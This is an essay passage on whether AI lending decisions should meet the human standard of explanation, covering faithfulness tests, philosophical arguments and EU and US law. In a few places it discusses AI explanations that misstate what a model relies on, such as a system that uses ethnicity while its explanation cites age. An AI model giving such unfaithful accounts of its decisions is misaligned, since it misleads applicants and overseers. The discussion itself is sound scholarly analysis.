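If an explanation is faithful, deleting its words should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. In this invented case, the explanation that agrees perfectly with the person is wrong about the model, and the faithful one scores zero for agreement. The deletion tests can also mislead, because a note with words missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the probability may fall just because the text is unusual.

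For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg objected to using human highlights to test faithfulness. They argued that human highlights show what a model ought to rely on, so agreement with them measures plausibility. They also pointed out that an explanation should work equally well for a model's wrong predictions. A person can't highlight the right reasons for a mistake she wouldn't make, and an applicant most needs a faithful explanation when the model is wrong.

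In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Chenhao Tan (2022) questioned the human explanations used in such comparisons. Collections of them mix different kinds, such as evidence for an answer, the mechanism that makes it true and a procedure for finding it, so a machine's explanation could differ from a person's only because it is of another kind. Tan also argued that explaining an answer can take a deeper understanding than giving it, and doubted that people can provide valid explanations for every task. His argument supports the same conclusion as Jacovi and Goldberg's, because imitating an invalid human explanation makes a machine's explanation more plausible but no more faithful.

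The contributors to e-SNLI already had the answer and had to say why it was right, so their explanations weren't reports of their own decisions. Their task was closer to that of the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected than to that of an officer describing her own judgement. Even when people explain their own decisions, the experiments on self-report suggest that they will leave out influences such as position and first impressions. A model that scored perfectly against their explanations would leave out the same influences.

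Scoring explanations by how closely they resemble people's can also make them more persuasive without making them more useful. In experiments reported in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), people agreed more with a prediction when its explanation fitted their intuitions. The paper also proves, under its assumptions, that an explanation derived only from the model can't help people recognise the model's errors unless they bring some intuition about the task. An officer who sees *spring* highlighted can tell that something is wrong because she knows the season shouldn't matter. If the bank had trained the explanation to match what officers usually say, it would have removed that clue.

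Human explanations are still worth collecting, as long as researchers establish faithfulness separately. A low agreement score can mean that the explanation is wrong about the model, or that the explanation is right and the model relies on something it shouldn't. Deleting *spring* and running the model again would show which is true. If the model does rely on the season, the bank should correct the model rather than the explanation.

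## Is it fair to hold machines to the human standard?

A bank could improve its model until the model's explanations were as good as its officers'. Some applicants would still get false or incomplete reasons, as they do now. Whether the bank could fairly stop there depends on whether we treat the human standard as a minimum a machine must meet before it takes over a decision from a person, or as the most anyone may ask of it.

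Someone can accept the human standard as a minimum for machines without accepting it as a limit on what we ask of them. If a cash machine miscounted as often as a tired cashier, the bank would repair it, even if it had tolerated the cashier's mistakes for years. The limit therefore needs a separate argument, and the usual one is that requiring more transparency could make predictions less accurate. If a more transparent model predicted defaults less well, the bank would lend to more people who can't repay and turn away more who can.

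Hinton warned regulators not to demand more explanation from machines than people can give. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) describe a related "Awful Human Argument", in which people cite the flaws of human decisions to promote algorithms. They object that machines often create new problems and draw attention away from what made the decision difficult. For example, a better forecast of defaults doesn't tell a bank how to treat people who missed payments because they were ill.

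Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overrate their understanding of judges and recruiters. They also suggested that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards could harm society. The Psychologist replied that "more accurate" is an important qualification and needs clear evidence in each field.

### The argument from equal opacity

Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known case for the limit. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

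1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people who complain that these systems should be more transparent are mistaken.
3. Therefore, people who make this complaint are mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to an explanation, and object mainly to the kind of explanation that regulators ask for. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. This is stricter than the standard for judges, who are appointed without having to give a full account of how they think. The committee accepted that its requirement might delay the use of neural networks.

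To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues cite evidence that intuition and first impressions influence people, who then invent respectable reasons for their decisions. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and they note that a judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it.

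Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics. From the design stance, you use knowledge of how the parts work together. From the intentional stance, you assume that the thing acts rationally on certain beliefs and goals. The intentional stance is the easiest way to predict a chess computer, because you only need to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

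People explain their actions from the intentional stance, by citing their beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. A description of her neurons would be longer and less useful. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that if beliefs and goals are enough to justify the actions of people, including judges and officials, something similar should be enough for algorithms.

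They borrow four kinds of explanation from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues. The applicant who scored 4 when she needed 5 could learn

- how much each factor counted (her two missed payments cost her six points)
- what would have changed the result (one missed payment fewer)
- which past borrower she most resembles, and whether that person repaid
- what proportion of people like her default.

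An officer could give any of these explanations, but the last two are mostly about other borrowers and could be true whatever rule the bank used. An explanation can therefore take a familiar human form without being faithful to that rule.

The first premise also mixes up two comparisons, one between mechanisms and one between explanations. The comparison between mechanisms is fairly safe, because nobody can follow the workings of a brain or a large network, and the network is at least easy to rerun. Whether the comparison between explanations holds depends on the case. People choosing between homes reported their priorities rather accurately, but people who picked a pair of stockings did not explain their choice accurately.

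### Faults and features without names

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that at least two kinds of situation call for higher standards for algorithms. The first is when a system's design explains what went wrong. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed, killing 189 people. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct this. That description is reasonable, but it omits the fact engineers most needed to know, that one broken sensor could bring down the plane.

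Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can matter for people too. If someone shouts obscenities because of a neurological disorder, we explain the shouting by the disorder, not by anything the person wanted. But we usually can't explain people this way, because we know too little about how brains produce beliefs and intentions. We know more about how algorithms work, and because we design them, we are more responsible for what they do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that higher standards for machines should be the default, although serious enough drawbacks could outweigh this default. They add in a footnote that a double standard might also be justified because people have a right to privacy and machines don't.

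The second situation is one where no intentional explanation exists. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values, and whose decisive feature is something like

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. The network may classify pictures accurately and still have nothing that we could call its reason.

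This second argument supports the minimum more than it supports a double standard. A system with no reasons that can be stated can't do what we expect of an officer, so it fails the human standard. The argument also applies better to pictures than to loan forms. A network might combine an applicant's details into features as strange as the one above, but the bank could still change her missed payments from two to one in the input and see whether the network would approve her.

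Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, later defended equal treatment as a default that other considerations can outweigh. He argues that when a machine takes over a person's job, we should start by applying the same norms to it. A good explanation of its decisions should be brief and let people predict its behaviour much better than chance, and at least as well as officials' explanations let us predict theirs. He doesn't name his critics, but he accepts part of Günther and Kasirzadeh's case, agreeing that a deeper explanation can be needed when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation nobody understands.

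The concession about malfunctions is larger than it looks, because a refused applicant often can't tell whether the model worked properly and may need the deeper explanation to find out. In practice, somebody has to be able to inspect the design before anything has visibly gone wrong.

Zerilli's test of prediction also has a weakness. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants have missed a payment, and 450 of them live in a certain district, as do 50 of the other 500. The model ignores payments, refuses everyone from the district and approves everyone else. If the bank says its model refuses people who have missed payments, that explanation correctly predicts 450 refusals and 450 approvals, or 90% of the decisions. But if the 450 refused applicants wait until the missed payments drop off their records and apply again, the model will still refuse them all because of where they live.

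Zerilli discusses a similar explanation, which attributes a model's scores to race when the model actually relies on age and criminal history. He grants that this is somewhat misleading but thinks it is still valuable if it predicts the scores accurately. It could alert an auditor to a racial pattern. But an applicant who wants to act on the explanation needs it to predict what the model would do if her circumstances changed, which is a much stricter test than predicting decisions about people as they are.

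### Different ways of being opaque

Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but attacks the second, because one of two equally opaque decision-makers can be more dangerous than the other. His extreme example comes from Nick Bostrom, who worried that an AI system might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would choose that, however little we understand people. A system that gave plausible, human-like reasons could even make matters worse by hiding the danger.

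Hill's less dramatic example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in ways we can recognise, but he worries that AI will discriminate in new ways that are better hidden. He argues that what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, while AI systems change quickly and developers train them on different data for different goals. If new kinds of people appeared as quickly and varied as much, Hill says, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either. So he thinks stricter demands on AI are not a double standard, because they don't depend on its being non-human.

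There is good evidence that machines make mistakes people wouldn't. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Hill's claim about people is less secure. The two stockbrokers in Slovic's study, for example, didn't agree very well about the same shares. But his argument only requires people to be alike in what they would never do, which is more plausible.

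Hill gives a good reason to demand more assurance from unfamiliar systems, but that assurance doesn't have to come from transparency. Doctors prescribed many drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown that the benefits outweighed the harms. A bank could similarly test a model on many unusual applications without understanding it. But tests may miss a rare failure that inspecting the mechanism would reveal, so the better we understand a system, the less we have to rely on tests.

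### Can a machine live up to its reasons?

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, also rejects the claim that humans and machines are equally opaque, but argues in favor of humans. He builds on McGeer's idea that stating a reason commits a person to acting on it. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience will therefore tend to apply that reason in later decisions, even if it was not her actual reason the first time.

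Peters contrasts this with a system that predicts reoffending. The system relies on ethnicity, but a separate program wrongly explains its outputs as based on age. The explanation will stay false until a programmer notices. A person who gave the same explanation might begin to rely on age. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent for this reason, especially in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check each other.

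He also infers that people's reasons are generally fairly reliable, because we don't constantly accuse each other of inconsistency. This is weak evidence when listeners see only one decision, as most refused applicants do.

His argument about machines assumes that the program giving the explanation can't influence the one making the decision. Peters had in mind methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around a single case. He thought engineers wouldn't want the explanation to constrain the black box, because this would remove the complexity that makes it accurate. (Peters notes that Rudin disputes this trade-off.)

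Engineers can now connect a model's stated reasons to its decisions. Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant and writes that it would accept one missed payment but not two. The bank can add this sentence to the model's instructions for all later cases, or train the model on decisions that follow it. It can then run a thousand old files through the model and count how often a single missed payment still leads to a refusal. If this almost never happens, the stated reason has become true of the model's decisions in the way Peters describes, and the bank has better evidence that the model follows its stated reason than it has for most of its officers.

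Peters is talking about training a model to make choices that fit its reports, whereas Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preferences more accurately. If a bank's model relied on applicants' neighbourhoods without reporting it, the bank would need Plunkett's kind of training to find this out and Peters's kind to stop it.

Peters's point still holds for a model if nobody has arranged for its later decisions to follow the reasons it gives. A model that wrote a reason for every refusal would also soon produce thousands of principles, some of which would conflict, and someone at the bank would have to decide which to keep. The commitment would be the bank's, and applicants would have to complain to the bank if the model's decisions didn't match it. So the difference Peters found is real, but it depends on how an institution uses its system, which the institution can change.

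### What a lender owes an applicant

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. The duties are partly epistemic, covering how a lender, for example, forms beliefs about an applicant, and partly practical, covering how the lender acts on those beliefs.

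Suppose a bank knows only that a model's low scores usually go to people who default. It refuses an applicant with a low score, but can't say whether the model factored in her steady job or lowered her score because of her address. Grant, Behrends and Basl could say that the bank has not properly considered her, even if the score is right and even if she never asks for an explanation.

A defender of opaque systems can reply that we often rely responsibly on things we don't understand. A doctor may trust a blood test without knowing its chemistry, but she knows what it measures and combines the result with everything else she knows about the patient. A bank that lets an unexplained score decide a loan application does neither. The same duty applies to a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch she has never examined, so people and machines are held to one standard, which a bank may break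 with either.

### One mistake in every case

According to *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book identifies opacity, damage and scale as the three essential features of harmful algorithms. Scale may be the most practical reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a bank officer, since a model that replaces every officer in a bank repeats its mistakes in every case it decides.

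Suppose a bank can divide its 100,000 applications a year evenly among 100 officers or give them all to one model. Suppose also that any decision-maker, human or machine, has a 10% chance of a flaw that leads it to wrongly refuse 2% of its applicants. On average, ten officers will have the flaw and will wrongly refuse 20 people each, for a total of 200. The model has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing 2,000 people and a 90% chance of wrongly refusing nobody, so its average is also 200.

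The averages don't show whether the same person is refused repeatedly. An applicant refused by a flawed loan officer can apply again and will probably get an officer without the flaw. If a model refuses her, it will keep doing so, and so will any other bank that uses the same model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by one employer or lender need not be a serious wrong, but becomes one when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities.

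Officers' mistakes are not fully independent either, because officers share training and prejudices. If all 100 had the same flaw, a second application wouldn't help. The uniformity that Hill values in people makes their mistakes easier to anticipate, but it also makes other people less likely to correct them.

Scale makes checking both more important and cheaper per decision. If a thorough audit costs $50,000, auditing the model costs 50 cents per application, while auditing every officer equally thoroughly would cost $50. Correcting the model also helps everyone at once. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that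 removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which greatly reduced the bias.

A model that decides every loan application is in some ways more like a bank's lending policy than like one of its loan officers. People already expect more of policies than of individual judgements. A bank writes its policy down, has lawyers review it and can show it to a regulator. Someone who wants to hold the model to a human standard could reasonably choose the standard for policies.

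### What the law asks of people and machines

The law holds people to different standards of explanation. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons for a verdict, while judges generally have to explain their judgments. English common law requires officials to give reasons in many situations, but it imposes no general duty to do so.

Courts also rarely investigate whether an official's reasons are faithful. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet member about his mental processes, and noted that nobody could question a judge that way. In 2019, however, the Court rejected the government's explanation that it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, because the evidence showed that this reason was contrived. The Court could compare the stated reason with the government's records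 of how it had made the decision.

American lenders face a stricter rule. They must give refused applicants specific reasons, or tell them they can request these, and they can't just say that the score was too low. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, whether an officer or a scoring system made the decision. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The rule therefore calls for faithful, short explanations of decisions by people and machines alike, but doesn't require a mechanism that anyone could follow.

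In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI in general. They found that the law tends to demand an explanation when a decision affects someone else, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is reason to suspect that it was. They recommended holding AI to roughly the same standard as people for now, though they said a different standard might be appropriate later. An explanation should give the main factors in the decision, whether changing a particular factor would have changed it, or why two similar cases came out differently. Engineers can often meet these demands by testing a system without examining its internal workings.

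European law requires more explanation of automated decisions than of human ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but it gives no matching right to someone whose application an officer refused on her own judgement.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract for about €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might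 be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

The ruling partly supports both sides of the philosophical debate. Like Zerilli and colleagues, the Court preferred a short explanation that an ordinary person can use to a full technical description. But it also required the explanation to describe what the system actually did, and let an authority examine information claimed to be secret. A human officer could object on privacy grounds to a similar examination of her mind.

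Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date of application. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Credit scoring belongs to the earlier group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved, but it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. An applicant who is refused credit probably can't count on it before December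 2027. Until then, the GDPR gives her a firmer basis for requesting an explanation if the decision was fully automated.

### What the refused applicant wants to know

For the applicant who scored 4 when she needed 5, how transparent the decision should be depends on what she wants to do about it.

If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs to know which facts made the difference and whether they are correct. If the second missed payment was the bank's own error, a faithful letter from an officer that mentions it would be enough. But the bank chooses what to mention. It could truthfully tell her that another 5,000 of income would have brought her to 5, which gives her nothing to dispute. Machine Learning for Science (2022) warns that when the two sides have opposing interests, developers can choose among methods of explanation, and a plausible explanation may make a decision impossible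 to contest. The applicant is safer if she can see all the facts the bank used and choose which of them to change in a rerun. Most officers could not offer that much, but it requires very little of the bank.

If someone suspects discrimination, no explanation of their own case will settle the question, whoever gives it. They or a regulator must see the pattern of decisions about many people. Officers can't supply that by explaining themselves, so the human standard is clearly too low here. Requiring machines to explain only what officers can would also stop a regulator from asking for a decision to be rerun with only the suspect factor changed.

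A loan applicant may just want to know whether the bank will lend to her next year. For that, she needs a rule that will still apply then. Monotonicity helps because it means that paying on time and earning more can't count against her. A loan officer's promise might be enough if the officer still works there and the officer's colleagues honor it. A model can apply the promised rule more consistently, but the bank may have replaced the model by then, so the bank itself would have to promise to treat her application the same way.

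Finally, she may want to learn how to avoid getting into difficulty with a loan. Even a perfectly faithful account of the bank's rule is little help, because she needs to know why people fall behind. An experienced loan officer may be able to tell her, even one who is mistaken about their own reasons for refusing her the loan. For this purpose the human standard is a demanding minimum, and a scoring model that only matches figures to outcomes doesn't meet it, however transparent it is.
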